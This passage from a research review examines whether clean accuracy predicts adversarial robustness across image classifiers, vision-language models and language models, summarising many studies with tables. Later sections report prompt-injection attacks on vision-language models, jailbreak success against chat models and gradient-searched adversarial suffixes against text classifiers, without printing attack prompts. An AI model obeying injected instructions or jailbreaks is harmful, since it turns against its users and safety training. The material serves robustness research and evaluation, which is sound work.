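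Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study the clean loss of adversarially trained models alone in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. Under a weak attack, more training data always lowers this loss. Under a stronger attack, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as data is added. Once the attack strength ε is at least as large as every mean, the loss rises with more data beyond some amount.

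These papers use a loss that depends on the size of the score rather than the share of errors, although Min and colleagues prove a similar result for errors in a deliberately simple two-dimensional problem. A robust classifier should ignore coordinates whose means are smaller than ε, like the 10,000 weak ones earlier. More data makes adversarial training do this more reliably, so the results don't mean that more data makes a model less robust.

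### Generated images

Since then, the largest gains from extra data on CIFAR-10 have come from synthetic images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can generate unlimited labelled training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

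| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The networks differ, and even the two in the middle rows had different amounts of training, so the gains can't all be attributed to the number of images. Still, clean and robust accuracy rise together, with no sign here that more data lowers clean accuracy.

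These gains are surprising because the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 alone, so the 50 million images it generated contain no information from new photographs. A lower bound like Theorem 6 would also apply to a method that first trains a generator and then a classifier, so generating images can't avoid it. Either adversarial training had been using the original 50,000 images poorly, or the diffusion model's design adds useful assumptions about what images look like, which would be the kind of prior knowledge Schmidt and colleagues had in mind.

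Huang and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy depends on more than the number of training images. They trained a network to match the diffusion model's internal features as well as to classify images. Without any generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. They also suspect that the realism of generated images matters less than earlier work assumed, and note that these images tend to be easier to classify than real ones.

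On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, adding four million generated images to the training data raised one network's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% and its robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%. Also training the network to match the diffusion model's features raised clean accuracy to 76.3% and robust accuracy to 56.4%, so the attack still lowers its accuracy by about 20 points.

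## Does clean accuracy predict robust accuracy in trained image networks?

In the Gaussian models, two equally accurate classifiers were also equally robust for some combinations of norm and data but not others. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy on photographs, and two early experiments had opposite results.

### Two studies that disagreed

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, attacked eight ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones generally needed larger image changes to cause an error, in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. Clean accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 75% for ResNet-152. They used ten training photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, all of which every network classified correctly. For one picture of a tiger shark, changing colour values by at most 1 step out of 255 was enough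 to fool VGG-16, which had a clean accuracy of 68%, while ResNet-50 took 5 steps and ResNet-152 took 9. Rozsa and colleagues suggested that better networks keep the classes further apart, which would help with both clean and altered images.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks, from a tiny one for phones with a clean accuracy of 41.5% to NASNet with 82.7%. They too looked for the smallest change that works, and concluded that higher accuracy generally comes with less robustness. For six of the networks, the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ change roughly followed

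size = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(clean error rate)

on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Halving the error rate takes about 0.02 off the size. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, or about 10 steps out of 255, and 0.011 for NASNet, or about 3.

The studies' different choices of networks can't fully explain their conflicting results. Both included VGG-16 and a 152-layer ResNet (in slightly different versions), and they ranked the two in opposite order.

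The attacks are a more likely cause. Rozsa and colleagues computed a direction once, from the gradient at the original image, and moved along it until the label changed. If the gradient turns along the way, this path can miss the nearest error and overestimate its distance. A network whose gradient turns quickly could therefore have looked robust in the 2016 test without being robust. Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient after every step. When they targeted one particular wrong label, a single step of any size produced it less than 3% of the time, while ten smaller steps worked very well on every network.

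The studies also measured slightly different distances. Su and colleagues fitted their formula to attacks that aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is usually further away than the nearest one, whereas robust accuracy depends only on the nearest error. Both studies left out images that a network already got wrong, which robust accuracy counts as errors.

The choice of images had little effect on the trend, which Su and colleagues found again when they repeated their test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The choice of measure can affect the results a great deal. In one test, an attack counted as successful only if it made the network score the wrong class higher by a fixed margin. Attacks almost never met this requirement against MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network that was one of the easiest to fool when measured by the smallest change needed. Some networks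 produce a wider range of scores than others, so the same margin is harder to reach on some networks.

### A line through six networks

Su and colleagues based their formula on the six networks on the frontier, meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Points on a frontier always slope downwards, because a network that is worse than another on both measures is excluded. The direction of the line therefore follows from the selection. Only its straightness is a finding about networks, and six points are not many to establish it.

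MobileNet-0.50-160 was less robust than AlexNet, the most robust network in the study, despite having a similar clean accuracy (59.1%, compared with AlexNet's 56.9%). In three families of networks, deeper versions were slightly harder to fool with ℓ∞ changes, and most were also more accurate. Robustness therefore tended to rise with accuracy within these families, although it fell as accuracy rose along the frontier.

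The formula also can't hold for much better networks. The size of the change it predicts falls to zero at a clean accuracy of 88%, so it would give an impossible negative size for an ordinary ImageNet network that Bunzel lists at 91.0%.

ARES-Bench, the benchmark presented in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, gives some support to Su and colleagues' general claim. Its tests include ordinary networks attacked with AutoAttack at a range of perturbation bounds. Several of the more accurate networks, such as the transformer Swin-B (83.4% clean), lost accuracy faster than others as the bound grew. ViT, an earlier transformer with a clean accuracy of only about 75%, was the most resistant. But pretraining on a larger image collection raised the clean accuracy of both designs while making ViT more robust and Swin less robust.

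All of these comparisons are between very fragile networks. If every ordinary network has a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual bound, as ResNet-50 does, there are almost no differences in robust accuracy for clean accuracy to predict.

### Changing only the training

How adversarial training changes clean and robust accuracy depends on its strength. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on clean images only and four with adversarial training, each at a different ℓ∞ bound. They then attacked every network at every bound with the usual step-by-step method.

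| Bound in training | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Among the four adversarially trained networks, the one with the highest clean accuracy is the most robust at 1/255 and the least robust at 8/255. At 2/255, a network with intermediate clean accuracy is the most robust. Whether accuracy and robustness appear to go together or conflict in these four networks therefore depends on the size of the test attack. The standard network does not follow the pattern of the other four at 1/255, since it has the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest accuracy under attack.

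The exchange rate also changes along the way, much as it did in the Gaussian data with 10,000 weak coordinates. Going from standard training to a bound of 1/255 costs two points of clean accuracy and gains 51 points at 4/255. Going from a training bound of 4/255 to 8/255 costs over four points and gains 0.2 in the same test. (AutoAttack would probably lower all the figures under attack.)

Hou and Liu also built a network that takes the size of the attack as an extra input. It reaches 93.9% clean accuracy at one setting of that input and 45.2% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 at another. A user who doesn't know whether an attack is coming has to choose one setting, and so can't count on both accuracies.

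### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy for all 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, followed by the scores of the most robust network in each setting. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Setting | Networks | Average cost | Cost, exact matches only | Leader, clean | Leader, robust |
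|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

(The captions under some of Bunzel's charts disagree with these figures. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy, when the average in the tables is 87.5%.)

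Bunzel found a counterpart for 184 of the networks, but 94 of these are stand-ins with a different design, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. For example, Bunzel matched WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust networks, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The stand-ins matter most on CIFAR-100, where only ten of the 38 matches are exact.

Even the exact matches are not controlled experiments. The ordinary ImageNet accuracies come from older training recipes, although better ones exist, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra data. Both differences probably make the loss of clean accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. They may help explain why two robust networks score 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts.

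ARES-Bench compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eleven ImageNet designs. Adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with drops ranging from 2.4 for ViT-B to 11.4 for Wide-ResNet-50. So the drop on ImageNet is typically between five and ten points, but it varies widely by design. A network with 75% clean accuracy could be an ordinary ResNet-50 that fails under any serious attack or a good robust transformer.

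The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has also shrunk over time. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. In July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard was from 2024. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer on generated CIFAR-10 images in 2026. It has slightly higher clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 leader but is less robust. Their best ImageNet network has lower clean and robust accuracy than the ImageNet leader.

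### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

Among robust networks alone, clean accuracy partly predicts robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists 17 robust ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 photographs with AutoAttack at 4/255. Their clean and robust accuracies have a correlation of 0.76 (R² = 0.58). A straight line fitted to the data typically misses a network's robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

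Some networks are much further off, including the pair mentioned earlier with clean accuracies of about 75% and robust accuracies of 38.8% and 53.6%. The less robust one is a Swin-B. The list contains two other Swin-Bs, and ARES-Bench, which used the same photographs, has a fourth.

| Swin-B network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench entry from 2022 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
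| ARES-Bench | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| RobustBench entry from 2024 (Xu) | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| RobustBench entry from 2024 (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 79.1% | 53.1% |

The networks in every row have the same design, so training must account for most of the differences between them. In one case, the network with 1.3 points higher clean accuracy has 18.5 points higher robust accuracy. In another, the network with higher clean accuracy is less robust. With 1,000 photographs, chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not 18.5.

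Hou and Liu report an even closer match in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 60.4% after standard training and 60.2% after adversarial training with a bound of 1/255. Under attack at 4/255, the standard network has an accuracy of 0.03% and the adversarially trained one 36.3%. The 36.3% may be too high. In a test at 8/255, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 36.8%, whereas Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report 21.8% for the same design under a similar attack. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate the 36-point gap between the two networks.

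### One recipe, many networks

Clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy far better when the networks share a training method. The ARES-Bench researchers adversarially trained twelve ImageNet networks with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and tested them at the same bound. The networks range from a ResNet-50 to the large transformer Swin-L.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
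| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| ViT-S | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.99. Each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 2.2 points of robust accuracy, and a linear fit is typically off by only 1.5 points. This is nearly as tight as some of the trends Miller and colleagues found for shifts that weren't chosen against a classifier.

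On the probit scale, the attack lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.85 and the Swin-L's by only 0.52. Linear classifiers on Gaussian data with equal noise would all lose the same amount to an ℓ2 attack, but here the networks with higher clean accuracy also lose less.

The recipe was not perfectly constant. ResNet-101, for one, had a shorter training schedule than the transformers. But further runs suggest that the line is more than an accident of these twelve networks. The researchers trained Swin-S with and without several common aids:

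- Without any of them, it reached 73.9% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy.
- Random alterations of the training images raised these to 74.5% and 49.7%.
- Blending pairs of training images as well gave 76.4% and 54.9%.
- Softening the labels, so that the network aims for slightly less than full certainty, gave 76.9% and 55.4%.

All four results lie within a percentage point of the line through the twelve networks. These aids mostly move a network along the line, as did the changes in training length and data that Miller and colleagues tried.

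Other adjustments moved the two accuracies slightly in opposite directions. A mild penalty on large weights raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.7. Starting Swin-B from a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.4. On 1,000 photographs, 0.2 points is two photographs, so the smallest of these differences mean little.

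Networks from other laboratories can be far from the line. The 2022 version of Swin-B has 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% robust accuracy, while the line predicts 52% robust accuracy. An older ResNet-152, trained against attacks of up to 16/255, has 67.0% clean accuracy and 41.0% robust accuracy, seven points more than the line predicts. The ARES-Bench version of ResNet-152 is more robust than the older one at 4/255, with 46.7%, but less robust at 8/255.

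The good fit may also depend on testing at the bound used in training. When Hou and Liu replaced ResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet-28-10 and trained with a bound of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.1% to 86.4% on clean images and from 43.1% to 45.1% under attack at 8/255. With a training bound of 1/255, the same replacement raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 94.7% but lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 20.5% to 14.1%.

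Clean and robust accuracy can also be related among networks without adversarial training, provided the attacks are weak enough that the networks still differ in robust accuracy. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* covers more than 31,000 networks trained on ImageNet and then on another image collection, with varied designs, amounts of data and training settings. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain many measurements, a single factor accounted for most of the variation in clean error, error on corrupted images and error under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

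This result is broad, but it is little help in choosing between good networks. Some of the 31,000 networks were trained on only ten images per class. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, a collection with many weak networks will show a link between the two in any case. In the same study, randomly altering the training images when there were 100 per class reduced errors under attack slightly, by about 0.7 points, without significantly changing clean accuracy.

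### One network, many recipes

Clean accuracy loses most of its power to predict robust accuracy when the network design is fixed and the method of adversarial training varies. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared several methods at 8/255 and averaged three runs of each. TRADES adds a penalty when a permitted change alters the network's answer, and MART gives extra weight to examples that the network gets wrong. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

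| Data and network | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9%, 46.7% | 79.7%, 47.6% | 77.9%, 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5%, 51.0% | 85.4%, 51.9% | 82.8%, 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6%, 25.0% | 55.4%, 24.5% | 49.8%, 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0%, 27.3% | 59.5%, 27.7% | 56.8%, 28.0% |

Switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES on CIFAR-100 lowers clean accuracy in both networks, but it lowers robust accuracy in the smaller one and raises it in the larger one. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the opposite effects on robust accuracy may be due to chance. The result is clearer for MART on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is about five points lower than with ordinary adversarial training in both networks, while robust accuracy is almost the same.

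Under ten steps of the usual attack, the ResNet-18 trained with MART scores 53.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.8% for ordinary adversarial training. That lead disappears under AutoAttack, which is stronger, so some apparent trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy depend on the strength of the attack.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also list CIFAR-100 results for ten methods, their own and nine from earlier papers, all with a ResNet-18. The correlation between clean and robust accuracy is −0.5. The two methods with the highest clean accuracy, 60.6% and 60.7%, have robust accuracies of 18.4% and 22.4%, while several with about 56% clean accuracy reach 26%. Ten results from different papers are weak evidence that robust accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises, but they show no sign of the two rising together, as they do in the twelve ARES-Bench networks.

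Changing a single training setting can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy. When Hou and Liu reduced the weight on the TRADES penalty from 2.0 to 0.2 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.5%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 41.5% to 3.3%.

Better training methods can still raise both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, Wang, Ye and colleagues' method improved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% on clean images and from 46.7% to 47.9% under AutoAttack. The method grew out of an experiment on training images close to the decision boundary, defined as those whose predicted class could be flipped by a change of 0.8/255. In one set of runs, they either limited the attacks on these images to 0.8/255 or left the images unmodified, and attacked the rest at the full 8/255. Robust accuracy hardly changed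 in either case, but clean accuracy differed between the two, and the small attacks improved it. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead made the network much less robust. In this experiment, which covers only one network design and one data set, part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training was lost without any gain in robustness.

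## Are larger and more capable models harder to attack?

The claim that scale improves robustness could mean that large models are more robust on average, that enlarging a model makes it more robust if the training method stays the same, or that clean accuracy is enough to rank models by robustness. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Shifts that nobody aimed at the model

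Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change. Averaged over six kinds of change, it roughly followed

attack success (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

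Doubling a model's size lowers the predicted rate by about four percentage points. The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50 and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters. DINOv2-G's actual rate was only 10.3%, though, the lowest in the study. The prediction reaches zero at 35 billion parameters, so the formula can't hold for much larger models.

In a separate fit against training data, attack success fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data. But the larger models usually had more training data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues put both model size and data into one formula, ten times the parameters lowered attack success by 12.5 points, and ten times the data lowered it by only 0.5.

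The six kinds of change were random shifts in colour and brightness, two sets of semi-transparent patterns laid over the image, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C, and the drawings and other artworks of ImageNet-R. None was chosen against the model being tested, so despite the paper's title, the formula describes accuracy under ordinary distribution shifts, where a link with clean accuracy is expected. Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks that use a model's gradients to future work.

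Even for these shifts, training can matter as much as size. Four versions of one network, all with 428 million parameters but trained on different image collections, had average rates from 18.5% to 27.1%. In another test, on ten easily distinguished classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 99.9% on clean images and 26.2% under the heaviest pattern. A ResNet-50 trained on a related pattern had the same clean accuracy but scored 87.2% under the heaviest pattern, slightly better than a version of DINOv2 more than three times its size.

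### Scaling up adversarial training

The clearest evidence that size helps at a fixed training method comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of one design, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the loss on test images with a formula of the form

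loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. (The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images.) A larger network lowers the first term and more data the second, but neither affects E.

However, adding parameters isn't always the best use of computation. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with the same training computation and a network less than a third of that size, because they could train it on more images. Their best network, which used more computation, reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

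The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level, and estimated that training a network to match it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

Their estimate of human performance comes from the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images, and the team judged from the answers that 727 no longer clearly showed their labelled class. The three humans would average 90.5% accuracy if they got all the other test images right. The close match with the formula may be partly luck, since so few people took part and the attacks targeted only one network. But the experiment casts doubt on the usual assumption that a change of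 8/255 never alters what a CIFAR-10 image shows.

Since then, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard has risen only to 75.3%. This fits the forecast of slow progress, although the lack of new entries since 2024 suggests that fewer people are working on the problem.

A larger model may also be no harder to attack when the test attack is much stronger than those used in training, as happened with Hou and Liu's larger network.

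The relationship can even reverse when a comparison mixes training methods. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ranked 63 adversarially trained networks by clean accuracy on ImageNet and by accuracy under a step-by-step attack at 8/255, and found a correlation of −0.42 between the two rankings. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are the same for every network, was 0.98. Given Hou and Liu's results, differences in the strength of the attacks used in training could explain the negative correlation.

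### Models that take both images and text

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, tested 13 of them on 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next or whether a robot has completed a task. They used 12 attack methods. Most alter the image, and one, prompt injection, adds a misleading instruction to the question.

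| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Prompt injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9 billion | 61.9% | 51.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33 billion | 66.9% | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | not disclosed | 67.2% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 68.3% | 46.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 68.9% | 47.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 71.2% | 45.2% | 66.0% |
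| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 72.8% | 45.4% | 64.3% |

Across all 13 models, a linear fit between clean accuracy and average attack success has an R² of 0.82. This is weaker support for ranking models by clean accuracy than it appears, because part of the link comes from how Lou and colleagues count successes. They include every wrong answer under attack, even those the model would have given anyway, and the models got 32.9% of the unaltered questions wrong on average. One of the twelve methods, which changes only a small region of the image, had an average success rate of 33.0%, a rate that reflects little besides clean error.

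The most accurate model on clean questions, Qwen3.5-122B, lost an average of 18.2 points of accuracy under attack, while the least accurate, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, lost 12.2. Across all 13 models, each extra point of clean accuracy came with only about 0.55 extra points of accuracy under attack. The more accurate models usually remained ahead, but by less than on clean questions.

Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy under the two most effective attacks less well. R² was 0.39 for the strongest attack on the image and 0.34 for prompt injection, so more than 60% of the variation is unexplained in both cases. Seed-2.0-Mini and Qwen3-VL-32B differ by 0.3 points in clean accuracy but by 11 points under prompt injection, and the 11-point difference is too large to be due to chance with 832 questions.

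The effect of size within a model family is small and uneven. Going from 9 to 122 billion parameters lowered average attack success in the Qwen3.5 family by two points, but prompt injection remained about as effective. This is a weak test of size, however, because the largest model uses only 10 billion of its parameters for each token. Kimi-K2.5, with a trillion parameters, resisted attacks about as well on average as models a small fraction of its size.

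Lou and colleagues also conclude that extra training in physical reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, because both models that had it were among the more vulnerable. One of them, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, was built from Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing those two is a fairer test of the training's effect. The extra training raised clean accuracy from 61.9% to 63.2% and lowered average attack success from 51.4% to 49.2%, but it made prompt injection slightly more effective.

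A determined attacker could probably do more damage than any of these figures show. Lou and colleagues prepared each attack once, without access to the 13 models, and used other networks to compute the image changes.

### When more computation at answer time helps

A model can also use more computation after training by writing out its reasoning before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this protects a model only if its training has prepared it for inputs similar to the attacked one, since reasoning helps little when the model has misread the image.

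The test used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a different group of networks. Each model classified every photograph twice, first giving only its answer and then describing the image in detail before answering. The table gives both accuracies.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
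| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The last two models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Among the three LLaVA models, the one with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy under attack. Having 72 or 90 billion parameters didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training.

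The results for reasoning are less decisive. McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant benefit on attacked photographs only for the two adversarially trained models. But LLaVA-v1.5, which was not adversarially trained, gained 6.5 points, and FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, which was, gained 9.5. With 200 photographs, the difference between those gains could easily be chance.

A second experiment gives stronger support. McDonald and colleagues attacked the three LLaVA models directly, with changes of up to 64/255, and counted the steps needed to produce a chosen wrong answer. As a crude way to add computation, they repeated a correct description of the image in the question and told the model to trust the text over the image. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The extra computation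 thus made the heavily trained model much harder to attack, though not immune. When changes were limited to 16/255, the lightly trained model also benefited, with steps rising from 18.8 to 27.2.

For a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, thousands of words of reasoning helped little on the attacked photographs until the part of the model that processes images was adversarially trained.

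Lou and colleagues' results with Qwen3.5-9B fit this account for images. Letting the model reason, which lengthened its answers from 76 to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), hardly changed the success rate of image attacks. The success rate of prompt injection rose from 54.6% to about 67%. One possible reason is that longer reasoning led the model to follow added instructions more carefully, since nothing in the question told it to distrust them.

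### General ability and robustness scores in language models

Language models have no single clean accuracy, so Ren and colleagues built a substitute. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined each model's scores into one number. They used the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then compared the models' ranking by this number with their ranking on six robustness tests.

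| Robustness test | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE, questions altered to fool older models | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++, a harder version | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | −0.28 |

More capable models do better on the first three tests, which use the same questions for every model. AdvGLUE's alterations seem to make little difference to the ranking, since scores on the unaltered questions had a correlation of 0.62 with general ability.

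A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models are, if anything, easier to jailbreak. The evidence is thin, because with 26 models a correlation must be at least about 0.39 in magnitude to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only one of the three is. Weak models may also look safer than they are because they can't carry out a harmful request competently. Ren and colleagues also reused jailbreaks prepared on other models, so the scores don't measure how each model would fare against an attack designed for it.

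Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked each model separately. They used the same method to turn ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into text classifiers. For each text, the strongest attack used the model's gradients to search for a short string that changed the model's answer when added to the end of the text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

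On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a third task, deciding which of two words is longer, clean accuracy rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, with no apparent gain in robustness. Results were also mixed for models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. Even when models are trained the same way, larger ones are not reliably harder to attack if the training includes no defence.

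Qwen2.5 chat models got steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack as their size increased. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, which the classifiers had not received. When they adversarially trained the classifiers, larger models learned more from each example, but smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation.

*FLUKE* (2025) compares three Llama-3.1 models on maths problems after small wording changes that aren't aimed at the model. Averaged over eleven kinds of edit, its score for lost robustness falls from 10.4% at 8 billion parameters to 3.8% at 70 billion, then rises to 5.4% at 405 billion. Edits involving negation remain hard for all three models.

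*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) varies how a text is split into tokens without changing its wording. On a multilingual maths test, models with 4 and 14 billion parameters have almost the same ordinary score, about 44 to 45, but splitting the text at random lowers the smaller model's score by 21.1% and the larger one's by 16.2%.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the computation spent on both the attack and adversarial training left the attacker better off. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that it might eventually disappear for large enough models.

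## What predicts robustness better than clean accuracy?

Clean accuracy ranks robust networks reliably only when they share a training recipe. Robust accuracy measured on ordinary test images is a better predictor of how well a network will withstand attacks on other images.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on 706 models, almost all adversarially trained. They took 187 from published work and trained the rest. The three main groups are 396 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ training bound of 8/255, 239 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, and 56 ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255.

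Li and colleagues tested the models on 23 image shifts: 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and four alternative test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker starts from the shifted image and has the same norm bound as in training. They also tested the models on ordinary images with six attacks that most of the models had not been trained against. AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 evaluations per model, so they used an attack about 32 times faster. On the RobustBench models, its results differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.16 points on average.

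### From ordinary images to shifted ones

Shifting the images lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ bound and 27 points for the ImageNet models. For most shifts, robust accuracy on ordinary images still predicted robust accuracy on shifted ones well, with a linear fit giving an R² above 0.9. Clean accuracy had no evident relation to robust accuracy on shifted images for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet.

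Here are five of the CIFAR-10 models. The last column averages over all the shifts.

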